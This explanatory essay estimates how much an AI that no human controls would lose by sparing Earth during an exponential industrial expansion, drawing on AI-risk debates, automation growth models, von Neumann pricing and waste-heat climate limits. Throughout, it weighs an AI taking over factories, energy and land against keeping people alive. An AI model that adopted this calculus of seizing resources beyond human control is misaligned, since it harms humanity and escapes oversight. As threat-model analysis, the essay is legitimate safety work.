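# The compounding cost of leaving resources unused at the start of an industrial expansion

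## What does it mean for an unused resource to have a compounding cost?

In economics, the opportunity cost of a resource is what someone gives up by not putting it to its best alternative use. A landowner who keeps a field as meadow gives up the wheat it could have grown. If the owner would have sold the wheat, the cost is one crop a year. The cost compounds if the owner would have used the wheat to sow more fields, because the owner also loses the crops from those fields, the fields those crops would have sown, and so on. A resource left idle early therefore eventually costs far more than it was worth at the time.

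The expanding industry in this report belongs to an artificial intelligence that no human controls and that builds for its own purposes. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether such a system would leave Earth habitable. In the industry they picture, robots and factories build mines, power plants, and more robots and factories. While nothing gets in its way, this industry grows exponentially, and its productive capacity doubles in every period of length D, the doubling time. An industry that starts with N₀ units of capacity has N₀ × 2^(t/D) units after a time t.

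Growth like this always runs into a ceiling set by some physical limit, such as waste heat on Earth, the Sun's output, or the speed of light. Because the growth is exponential, even a large increase in resources can delay the ceiling by only a short time. In *The future of growth*, Magnus Vinding recounts a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who supposed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year (about tenfold a century) and that solar panels supply all of it. The panels would cover all of Earth's land in less than 350 years, and the oceans too by year 400. Oceans cover more than two-thirds of the planet, but using them delays the ceiling by only roughly half a century.

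An expanding AI begins with very few resources, nearly all of them on Earth. Earth is negligible beside the Sun, let alone the galaxies, but is it negligible to an AI that has not yet reached the Sun?

### Two ways of measuring Earth

People who expect AIs to leave Earth alone often point out how small it is. In a 2017 piece for Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, wrote that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and that space is hostile to humans but friendly to suitably designed robots. He expected most AIs to be more interested in space than in life on Earth, and to transform the Solar System through self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi grants that humans and AIs compete for land but considers the competition temporary. He thinks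 AIs will find much better energy sources in space and may then leave most of Earth to people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against this kind of reasoning in a 2024 Twitter thread that became MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was responding to effective accelerationists ("e/accs"), who want AI development to go faster. Some had claimed that the Solar System is so large that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, will have no use for Earth's resources.

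Yudkowsky pictured an AI that has built a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around the Sun that catches all its light. To keep Earth lit, the AI has to leave a hole in the shell. Earth's disc covers πr²/4πR² of the sphere at its distance from the Sun. With a radius r of 6,400 kilometres and a distance R of 150 million kilometres, this is about 4.54 parts in ten billion. By leaving the hole, the AI gives up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the fortune of about $170 billion once held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77.18, and he will not send a stranger that amount just because he is so rich.

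The analogy is narrow, as Yudkowsky stressed. Arnault would happily spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted one, and whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting it, not on the size of his fortune. Yudkowsky added that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone's body going. An AI that cared about people could therefore look after them even in a much smaller Solar System, while an AI that did not care would take all the sunlight even in a much larger one. This is a good reply to the argument that Earth is safe because space is big, but it does not settle how weak a wish to spare Earth could be and still suffice when sparing it takes so little of the Sun's output.

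The argument is also static, because its figure is a share of a fixed income at a single moment, when the shell is finished and the AI already collects the Sun's whole output. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss growth, or what Earth was worth to the AI while it was still expanding from its first factories. He didn't need to, since his point holds for any positive cost. But his 4.5 parts in ten billion measures the cost of sparing Earth only at the end of the expansion, and an AI that wanted Earth to stay habitable would have to start bearing costs at the beginning.

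Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it has nearly all the resources an AI could use on its first day. Practically every mine, power station, chip factory and data centre is on Earth, and only satellites and some probes are elsewhere. An AI can't use the rest of the Sun's light without collectors in space.

An AI that spared Earth would still use some of that first-day share, because it would need some of Earth's resources to begin. It might run the existing factories and build more, while avoiding whatever would ruin the climate, the oceans or the farmland. How much of the share it gives up depends on how much it must hold back to avoid that damage, and the cost depends on what happens to the initial shortfall as the industry grows.

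### From a forgone fraction to a delay

Suppose two industries each have 100 units of capacity and double every year. One starts with all 100 in use, while the other leaves 5 unused and so starts with 95.

| Year | Larger industry | Smaller industry | Absolute gap | Smaller as a proportion of larger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 27 days |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,040 | 160 | 95% | 27 days |
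| 10 | 102,400 | 97,280 | 5,120 | 95% | 27 days |

Ten doublings multiply everything by 1,024, including the gap between the two industries, so each unit left idle at the start leaves the industry 1,024 units smaller by year ten. The seed-corn reasoning is correct about this absolute loss. Returning the 5 idle units in year ten would not repair it, since by then they equal only about a thousandth of the gap. But the smaller industry is still behind by the same proportion as on the first day, and it reaches each size 27 days after the larger one does.

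The 27 days follow from the growth law. Suppose an expander forgoes a fraction f of its starting stock, so that it begins with (1 − f)N₀ where it could have had N₀. Let d be the extra time it needs to reach the size it would otherwise have had at time t. Then:

(1 − f) × N₀ × 2^((t + d)/D) = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

The starting stock N₀ and the factor 2^(t/D) appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves 2^(d/D) = 1/(1 − f), and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the delay:

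**d = D × log₂(1/(1 − f))**

With f = 0.05 and D = 1 year, d is 0.074 years, or 27 days. This delay doesn't depend on the time t, so it is the same in every row of the table.

When the forgone fraction f is small, the delay is roughly 1.44 × f × D, where D is the doubling time, so it is proportional to f. For large fractions the delay grows slowly at first. Forgoing half the starting stock delays the expansion by exactly one doubling time, forgoing 90% by 3.3 and forgoing 99% by 6.6. The delay approaches infinity only as f approaches 1, because an AI with nothing to start from can't expand. The two measures of Earth give very different delays. With a one-year doubling time, an expander that forgoes 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its stock falls behind by about a fiftieth of a second, while one that forgoes half falls behind by a year.

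Every such delay is proportional to the doubling time, D, which we can only guess for an AI-run industry. If the two industries doubled monthly, the one missing 5% would be a little over two days behind.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that f is a fraction of productive capacity, not of mass or land area. A desert may cover far more land than a power station but contribute far less capacity, so an AI that left the desert alone might forgo almost nothing. The second is that the sacrifice is a single cut at the start, after which both industries grow at the same rate. Some kinds of restraint would instead slow growth. Suppose the second industry starts with the full 100 units, but a rule lengthens its doubling time by 5%, from 1 year to 1.05. After ten years it has about 73,600 units against 102,400, which puts it at 72% rather than 95% of the first industry's size and 174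 days behind. After twenty years it is 348 days behind. Slower growth makes all three columns worsen with time, so whether sparing Earth means a smaller start or slower growth can matter more than the size of the fraction.

### Gap, proportion and delay

The absolute gap, the proportion lost and the length of the delay are three measures of loss. After a one-off sacrifice, only the absolute gap compounds. Much of the dispute over whether an AI would spare Earth comes from people switching between these measures, often without saying so.

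The gap and the proportion behave even more differently when growth reaches a ceiling. Suppose both industries must stop at 102,400 units. The larger one gets there after ten years, when the gap has doubled every year to reach 5,120 units. The smaller one gets there 27 days later, which brings the gap to zero and the proportion to 100%. The smaller industry has permanently lost about 27 days of output at full capacity. That loss may be trivial if the industry goes on running for a million years, but it may be serious if a rival used the 27 days to claim something both of them wanted.

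In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the stars, and measured that loss in two of these ways. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars. If their energy ran computers that simulated human minds, he estimated, every second of delay would forfeit about 10²⁹ potential lives. If each star supported only ten billion biological humans, the figure would still be over 10¹³. These losses are enormous in absolute terms but tiny as a proportion of what is at stake, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that anyone can realistically affect last years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of never settling the stars at all by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The loss he describes does not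 compound. Each second of delay forfeits the same amount because he counts the steady output of a region already fully settled, much like the 27 days at full capacity.

People arguing about AI have tended to measure this cost in different ways. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, measured a small saving of time in absolute terms, by the number of extra galaxies an AI could reach. He was answering the suggestion that an AI might ignore the living world and mine asteroids. He replied that it can take both, and that burning the biosphere would give it extra energy early on. He recalled, from a calculation he had not checked in years, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That energy could speed up the AI's thinking, its designs or its probes, and an earlier start would let it catch more galaxies before the expansion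 of the universe carried them out of reach.

In a reply beneath the post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, urged Soares to put numbers on the cost. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", which he considered a minuscule reduction in what it could eventually have. These estimates are a proportion and a delay, and they do not contradict Soares, because a billionth of the reachable universe may well contain a galaxy.

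In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He calculated that this delay would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would ultimately reach, and inferred that a very small motive to keep people alive could be enough. A commenter objected that a billionth could still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars the AI could use for something it liked better. Greenblatt agreed that the amount is very large in absolute terms, but said that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up something like a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources.

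Neither disputed the arithmetic, but they disagreed about how an AI's preferences would work. An AI that compares a living Earth with everything else it could make of a galaxy will weigh Earth against all hundred billion stars, while one that devotes a small part of its resources to minor concerns will consider a billionth of them a small sacrifice.

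## How fast could an AI-run industry grow?

Whoever leaves resources unused at the start of an expansion falls a fixed number of doublings behind, so the time lost depends on how long each doubling takes. Physical output now doubles every few decades. Several researchers estimate that an industry without human workers could double its output in about a year, and later much faster.

Industry can't manufacture people, and this limits how fast it can grow. A firm can buy a second lathe but can't order a second machinist, and a new plant is useless if nobody can staff it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Binder supposes that AI becomes able to do all the cognitive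 work people do. Such an AI could also operate robots, which need much the same parts as cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Factories could then make workers along with everything else, and an economy could put its output back into more mines, power stations, factories and robots.

### Measuring the rate

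If $100 worth of machinery makes $50 worth of new machinery a year, beyond replacing what wears out, the stock grows by half each year. Real industry is harder to measure because its branches depend on each other. Steelworks need electricity, power stations need steel, and both need machine tools.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry needs from the others. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. One entry might give the electricity used to smelt aluminium, and another the aluminium used in aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The entries are in dollars, but they are detailed enough to track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely.

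John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) gives a method for turning such a record into a growth rate. For any given mix of industries, the method divides the amount of each good the economy makes in a year by the amount it uses. A machine counts as an input at the start of the year and as a slightly more worn output at the end. The good with the lowest ratio limits growth, because nothing that needs it can keep expanding faster than it does. The economy's maximum growth rate comes from the mix that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible.

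Binder applied the method to the most recent detailed American table, which covers 402 industries in 2017, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. With construction time included, output would still double in well under two years. Tables for other advanced economies give similar rates. Robots and computer chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the growth rate. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

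These figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers and wages. His central estimate for methods suited to cheap robots is a doubling every four to eight months. Such an industry would not need offices. It could also use less durable equipment, because the stock of equipment would double so often that a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all of that time. The saving on offices is fairly certain, but how much cheaper and shorter-lived the equipment could be is closer to guesswork.

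### A slow start, and the limit set by energy

Today's economy could not immediately grow this fast because it produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more robots are scarce. Binder modelled the changeover with a coarser, 71-sector version of the table. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. The economy would double annually only after this changeover. An expander would go through the slower years first, while nearly everything it owns is still on Earth, so a shortage of something important in those years could delay it by more than the one-year figure suggests.

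Energy remains the tightest bottleneck even after the changeover. Steelworks produce enough steel to replace themselves in under three weeks, but current solar farms need about a year and a half to generate the electricity used to make an equal number of new ones. An industry that runs on them can't multiply much faster than that. Fossil fuels allow quicker growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but coal and gas would last far longer, and burning them would harm the climate before supplies ran short. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy that refused to burn fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Refusing would leave its starting stock intact but slow its growth, so it would fall further behind an industry that burned them for as long as that industry had fuel.

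Solar power could improve a great deal, since most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive decades outdoors. By one calculation, a minimal solar system built to last a single year could generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, and could double within weeks even after counting the factories that make it. It would need types of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Chips and robots have longer supply chains, and it is much less clear whether they could keep up.

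All of this describes an economy that people own. An AI expanding for its own purposes would have no consumers to supply, so it could reinvest nearly everything. But it might also have no human workers, whereas in Binder's account of the boom, large numbers of people may move into factory work until there are enough robots. An AI that drove people out too early would further slow its growth at the start, when it is already slow.

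### Growth that speeds up

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a tentative research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also considers what happens as technology improves. It divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching and advising them through their phones. Output might double as workers become more productive, triple as firms are run better, and double again as office staff move into manual jobs, for a total gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, since they are quicker to copy than large ones.

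Davidson and Hadshar estimate the time for the first robot doubling in two ways. American manufacturing adds about a dollar of value a year for every two dollars of physical capital it uses, which implies a doubling time of two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one year or less. Alternatively, a $100,000 humanoid that does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. Building the necessary new factories in a hurry raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and free AI labour in design and planning brings it back to about one. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method and put less weight on the second. Their appendix also concludes more loosely that early doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

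Growth accelerates as robots become cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the robot population grows twice as fast. To guess how soon that would happen, Forethought looked at how many times production must double in other industries before costs halve. It takes about 3 doublings for the economy as a whole, 2 to 10 for energy technologies and only 0.2 for computer chips, which are an outlier. Forethought expects robots to take between one and five.

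Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. Then the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. At that rate, even infinitely many doublings would take only 3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years. That is impossible, so some physical limit must stop the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that rob populations could double in days or weeks at the limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Flies are a poor guide to how fast factories can grow, but they show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. The note also acknowledges that its calculation ignores factories and other equipment, which may get cheaper more slowly than robots do.

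An early delay leads to a larger gap in size if growth accelerates. With a one-year doubling time, an industry that starts 5% smaller than another is 27 days behind it. If each industry speeds up as it grows, the smaller one follows the same path as the larger, still 27 days late. But by the time the larger one doubles every 27 days, the smaller one is only half its size, whereas at a constant doubling time it would have stayed at 95%.

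### Robot production now

Robot production is starting from a modest level. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current output in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
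| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Sales of humanoid robots are growing fastest, but from a tiny base. Most buyers want them for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to see how quickly output could rise if robots suddenly became useful. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it. In the most comparable cases, the annual multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong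 movement of a joint. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other uses.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Binder's model reaches tens of millions of robots within a few years. Some of the difference comes from assumptions, since Denain and Rivière leave human managers in charge and mostly set aside robots that build robots. Some may come from the model's coarse tables, which have only 71 sectors and group gearboxes with other machinery, so the model can't show a gearbox shortage. The Epoch figures are a better guide to the first few years, while the tables are more informative about later years.

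### Objections to an industrial explosion

Many economists expect far less growth from AI. Binder cites a Nobel laureate who put its contribution to American GDP at about 1% over a decade, and replies that the economist essentially assumed AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. The two estimates are compatible, because the economist predicted AI's near-term effect on GDP, while Binder calculated how fast physical output could grow if machines had already replaced all labour. A sceptic can accept Binder's arithmetic and still doubt that machines will replace all labour.

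In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined that doubt at length. They defined explosive growth as 30% a year or more, which would double world output in about 2.6 years, and gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by such growth this century.

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general formula. If machines can do everything except a fraction f of tasks, output rises by a factor of

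f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With f = 0.1 and ρ = −1, output rises 100-fold. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, no task can stand in for any other and the factor shrinks to 1/f, which gives Binder's 20-fold for one task in 20. With f = 0.25 and ρ = −2 the gain is only eightfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu grant that numbers like these could plausibly prevent explosive growth, though they consider them rather pessimistic. Both replies assume that people are available for the leftover work. An AI with no human workers would have nobody to reassign, and a single essential task beyond its robots could stop it altogether.

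Another objection is that automation will spread slowly. Binder argues that slow adoption would postpone the explosion by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They add that automating the last tasks brings the largest gains, because each of those tasks had been limiting the output of everything else, so even long, gradual automation could end in rapid growth. For an AI-run industry, slow adoption would delay the start of the doublings but have little effect on their speed.

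Governments might also ban the robots. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to hold growth down for decades. They note that England once banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers got both out from the 1780s until Parliament repealed the bans in the 1840s. Binder makes a similar point about states that would fall behind their neighbours. Rules could keep an AI from acquiring factories, but they would do little to restrain one that people no longer controlled.

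Scarce natural resources are a firmer obstacle because they are certain to limit growth eventually. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use on Earth could grow about a thousandfold and built-up land about a hundredfold. That leaves room for explosive growth, but only briefly. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings and a thousandfold increase takes ten, so an industry that doubled every year would reach these limits within about a decade.

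### What a machine is worth early on

Von Neumann's model also gives a price for each resource. Each process in the model turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others in one unit of time. Doubling every input to a process doubles its output, and the economy reinvests everything beyond the necessities of life. Von Neumann looked for a state in which all the processes in use expand by the same factor each period, and for the prices and interest rate that go with it. Competition keeps any process from earning a profit above interest, and nobody runs a process that makes a loss. If the economy produces more of a good than it can use, the price of that good is zero.

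Under these conditions the interest rate equals the growth rate. HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, gives a short proof that compares the total value of what the economy uses in a year with the total value of what it produces. Every good with a price grows by the growth factor, so the value produced is the value used times that factor. Every process in use earns exactly the interest rate, so the value produced is also the value used times the interest factor, and the two factors must be equal.

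If owners reinvest all their profits, an industry that doubles every year has an interest rate of 100%, so one machine today is worth two machines next year. If they consume part of their profits, HET Website shows that the growth rate falls to the interest rate times the fraction of profits they save. If owners earned 100% and saved half, their industry would grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. An extra machine would still earn 100%, so the 50% growth rate would understate the opportunity cost of leaving one idle.

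How much a unit is worth depends on its kind. Take an industry with only machines and power plants. Each machine this year becomes 1.5 machines and 1 power plant next year, and each plant becomes half a machine and 1 plant. With m machines and p plants, next year's totals are:

machines: 1.5m + 0.5p

plants: m + p

The industry starts with 100 machines and 100 plants and doubles every year, so it has 200 of each after one year and 400 of each after two. The table shows how much smaller the combined total is later if the industry starts with one fewer machine or one fewer plant.

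| Year | Missing after the loss of a machine | Missing after the loss of a plant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1,365 | 683 | 2.00 |

In the long run, losing a machine reduces output by twice as much as losing a plant, and von Neumann's prices for the two have the same ratio. If a machine is worth 2 and a plant is worth 1, next year's yield is worth 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4 from a machine and 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 from a plant, so each doubles in value.

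The forgone fraction f in the delay formula should be measured by value, using these prices. A machine is worth 2 and a plant 1, so 100 of each are worth 300 in total. A missing machine makes f 2/300 and delays the industry by about 3.5 days, while a missing plant makes f 1/300 and delays it by about 1.8 days. Counting objects instead would make f 1/200 in both cases and wrongly give the same delay.

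Machines and plants can partly replace each other in this example because either can produce both. Suppose instead that each machine needs its own plant to run, and that the industry has 100 machines but only 60 plants. Forty machines stand idle. Losing an idle machine would have no immediate effect, while losing a plant would stop a working machine. When inputs can't replace each other, the scarce one has most of the value, and the idle machines regain theirs only as the industry builds more plants.

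Von Neumann assumed that natural resources were available without limit. For a young industry on Earth, this is nearly true of sunlight, seawater and ordinary rock, since there is more of each than its first factories could use. It is not true of rich ores or easily reached fuels. Most of Earth's initial value to such an industry therefore lies in equipment that people have already built, such as chip factories, machine tools and power stations. The rest of the planet becomes valuable as the industry grows large enough to run short of land, or of air and water to carry away its heat.

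## How long would sparing Earth delay an expansion?

An AI that wanted Earth to stay habitable would have to leave people part of today's economy. It would also have to give up some fast but dirty ways of growing, and stop adding factories on Earth before their heat made the planet unlivable. At the one-year doubling time Binder found for a fully automated economy, some of these would delay the expansion by days and others could delay it by years.

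### Leaving people what they already use

People's needs are largest relative to the resources an AI could use at the start of its expansion. If all 8.2 billion people lived as densely as the people of Bangladesh, the most crowded of the world's large countries, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would fill about 4% of the land. Farms cover another 34%, and shrinking them without causing hunger would take many years. People also use nearly all the raw materials the world now produces. If an AI left all of this alone in its first year, it would have almost nothing to build with.

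Sparing Earth's land would add the least to the delay, because a young industry has little use for land. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, a technical study of energy supply, Binder estimates that thin solar panels covering all of Earth's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. Panels on a tenth of the land, all of it desert, could therefore supply thirty times today's energy use, enough for nearly five doublings. Solar farms would not have to compete with crops until then. Even after that point, an AI that spared every farm and home would give up 38% of the land, and with it less than one doubling of solar power.

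The existing mines, power stations and factories matter more, because the first doublings depend on them. Suppose the AI takes over an economy with 100 units of capacity, and 10 of them must keep growing food, pumping water and heating homes. The other 90 double every year. After ten years the AI has 92,170 units instead of 102,400, which puts it about 55 days behind. It would be just as far behind if it had started with only 90 units. People's needs stay fixed while the industry grows, so they take up a tenth of its capacity at the start and about a ten-thousandth after ten years.

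The AI loses more time if people's consumption grows along with the industry. If people always received a tenth of the output, the industry would grow by 90% a year instead of 100%, and it would reach 102,400 units nearly ten months late. So promising people a fixed amount would delay the expansion much less than promising them a fixed share.

The size of the fixed amount depends on what people keep. If the world consumed four-fifths of its output, as Americans do, and the AI left all of that consumption alone, the AI would have only a fifth of the economy to multiply and would start 2.3 years behind. People need far less than that to survive. They can live without new cars, offices and airports, and the equipment that a robot industry needs most, such as machine tools and chip factories, does little to feed anyone in the short run. Farms and waterworks are of little use to a robot factory,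 so people and the AI would mostly compete for electricity, fuel and transport.

Some of what people consume would also benefit the AI, because it needs human workers until it has enough robots, and those workers have to eat. If it seized the food supply on its first day, it would gain some tractors but lose its labour force. Feeding people stops benefiting the AI only when robots can do all the work, and by then the industry may be several times larger. If it has grown eightfold, to 800 units, reserving the same 10 units delays the expansion by about a week.

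### Growing more slowly

A restraint that lowers the growth rate costs more the longer it lasts. To see how long an expansion might last, compare the energy that people use now with the energy of the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a figure of 180,000 terawatt-hours for the world's energy use in 2022, or about 20 terawatts on average. Sunlight reaches Earth's distance from the Sun with a strength of 1,360 watts per square metre. Over a whole sphere at that distance, 150 million kilometres in radius, this adds up to about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The number of doublings from one to the other is

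log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44

An industry that began with humanity's present energy supply and doubled it every year would use the Sun's whole output after 44 years. A rule that lowered its growth rate by 1% throughout would delay this by about 160 days.

However, a rule that protects Earth would slow growth only while the industry is on Earth, which has room for roughly eight to ten of the 44 doublings. Growth that is 1% slower for eight doublings would delay the expansion by about a month, growth that is 10% slower by about eleven months, and growth at half speed by eight years. The length of the delay therefore depends mostly on how much slower the clean methods are.

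With today's technology, an automated economy would grow much more slowly on solar power than on fossil fuels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder compared an economy using today's energy mix, which is mostly fossil fuels, with one running on today's solar farms. The first could double about every 7 months, and the second would need about 17. (The first figure is shorter than Binder's usual one year because here he assumed that factories ran at an emergency pace and removed the equipment that serves only human workers.) Each doubling with today's solar panels would therefore put an AI another ten months behind one that burned fuel, for a total delay of two and a half years after three doublings.

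An AI that wanted to protect the climate would have little reason to avoid fossil fuels at the start, though, because most of the emissions come from the later doublings. If fuel use kept pace with output, three doublings at seven months each would burn about as much fuel as the world now burns in six years. Five doublings would burn 27 years' worth, and eight would burn 220 years' worth. So an AI could burn fuel for its first few doublings, do some further damage to the climate, and switch to solar power as soon as it had something better than today's panels.

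Binder's minimal solar design could double in weeks, so an AI that had it in time would lose almost nothing by giving up fossil fuels. The panels are a thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over fields, which machines would unroll and staple to the ground. But nobody yet makes the necessary solar cells at scale, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use. Seawater contains more iodine, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Any of these problems could delay the switch to this design, and each doubling that the AI had to make with today's panels instead would set the expansion back ten months.

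### Waste heat

Clean energy postpones the conflict between industry and a habitable Earth but doesn't end it, because nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat, even if producing it emits no carbon dioxide. This waste heat hardly matters today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7. Seven doublings would multiply the waste heat by 128, to about 5 watts per square metre, nearly twice what those gases trap now.

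To find the warming, Balbi and Lingam used a simple balance between the energy that reaches Earth's surface and the energy that leaves it:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight, A is the fraction that Earth reflects (about 0.3), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. On the right, T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and τ measures how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere. Without waste heat, Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Comparing the balance with and without waste heat removes τ and σ, and leaves

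**warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^¼ − 1]**

The table applies this formula to an industry powered by fuels or nuclear reactors. Balbi and Lingam took the dangers in the last column from earlier climate and ecology studies and used them as thresholds.

| Doublings from today's energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1.5°C | Adds to greenhouse warming |
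| 9 | 21 | 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | Large regions too hot for people and many other mammals |
| 12 | 165 | 40°C | Close to the point where Earth starts to lose its water |

By this formula, the thousandfold growth in energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu thought possible on Earth would warm the planet by about 12 degrees, which would make it barely habitable for people even though the industry would still fit.

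The model treats the planet as a single point and leaves out other changes to the atmosphere that extra heat would cause, so Balbi and Lingam expect it to understate the warming. But it gives the temperature at which Earth would eventually settle, and oceans warm slowly, so an industry that doubled every year could be well past its ninth doubling before Earth was 6 degrees warmer. These errors don't change the dates much, because the heat doubles every year. Even machines that gave off a tenth as much heat would gain the AI only 3.3 more doublings.

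Solar power on the ground also heats the planet. The sunlight would have arrived anyway, but dark panels absorb some that would otherwise have gone back into space. If a panel reflected nothing and turned all the light into electricity, each watt of electricity would add only 0.3 watts of heat. Binder's advanced panels are about 25% efficient, so they absorb four watts of light for each watt of electricity and add about 1.2 watts of heat. Panels would add less heat than this over dark forest, which reflects little light, and might add more over pale desert.

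Unlike other power sources, ground-based solar runs out of land. Panels would cover all of it after about eight doublings, and if they were perfectly black, they would warm the planet by roughly 8 degrees. An AI that depended on them would therefore take the last of the farmland at about the same time as an industry powered by fuels or reactors would make the planet dangerously hot.

An AI that could build large structures in space might also shade the planet. To cancel the heat of nine doublings, a sunshade would have to block about 9% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Crops could probably grow in that slightly weaker light, but the shade would have to get bigger with every doubling. At twelve doublings it would block about 70% of the light, and most crops would fail. Shading might therefore give an AI two or three more years on Earth, after which it would have to expand elsewhere or stop.

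### Moving industry into space

An expanding AI has to move most of its industry into space eventually, whether or not it cares about Earth, because nearly all the energy and matter is there. If it spares Earth, it has to move sooner. The delay depends on how much harder an early move is than a late one.

Suppose two AIs each start with 1 unit of industry and double it every year. The careful one stops growing on Earth at 128 units, after seven doublings, and the careless one stops at 4,096 units, after twelve. Once each stops, it ships everything it makes into space, where industry also doubles every year. Transport uses up half of what they ship.

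| Year | Careless AI | Careful AI | Careful as a proportion of careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 100% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,112 | 52% |
| 15 | 18,432 | 16,448 | 89% |
| 20 | 526,336 | 524,352 | 99.6% |

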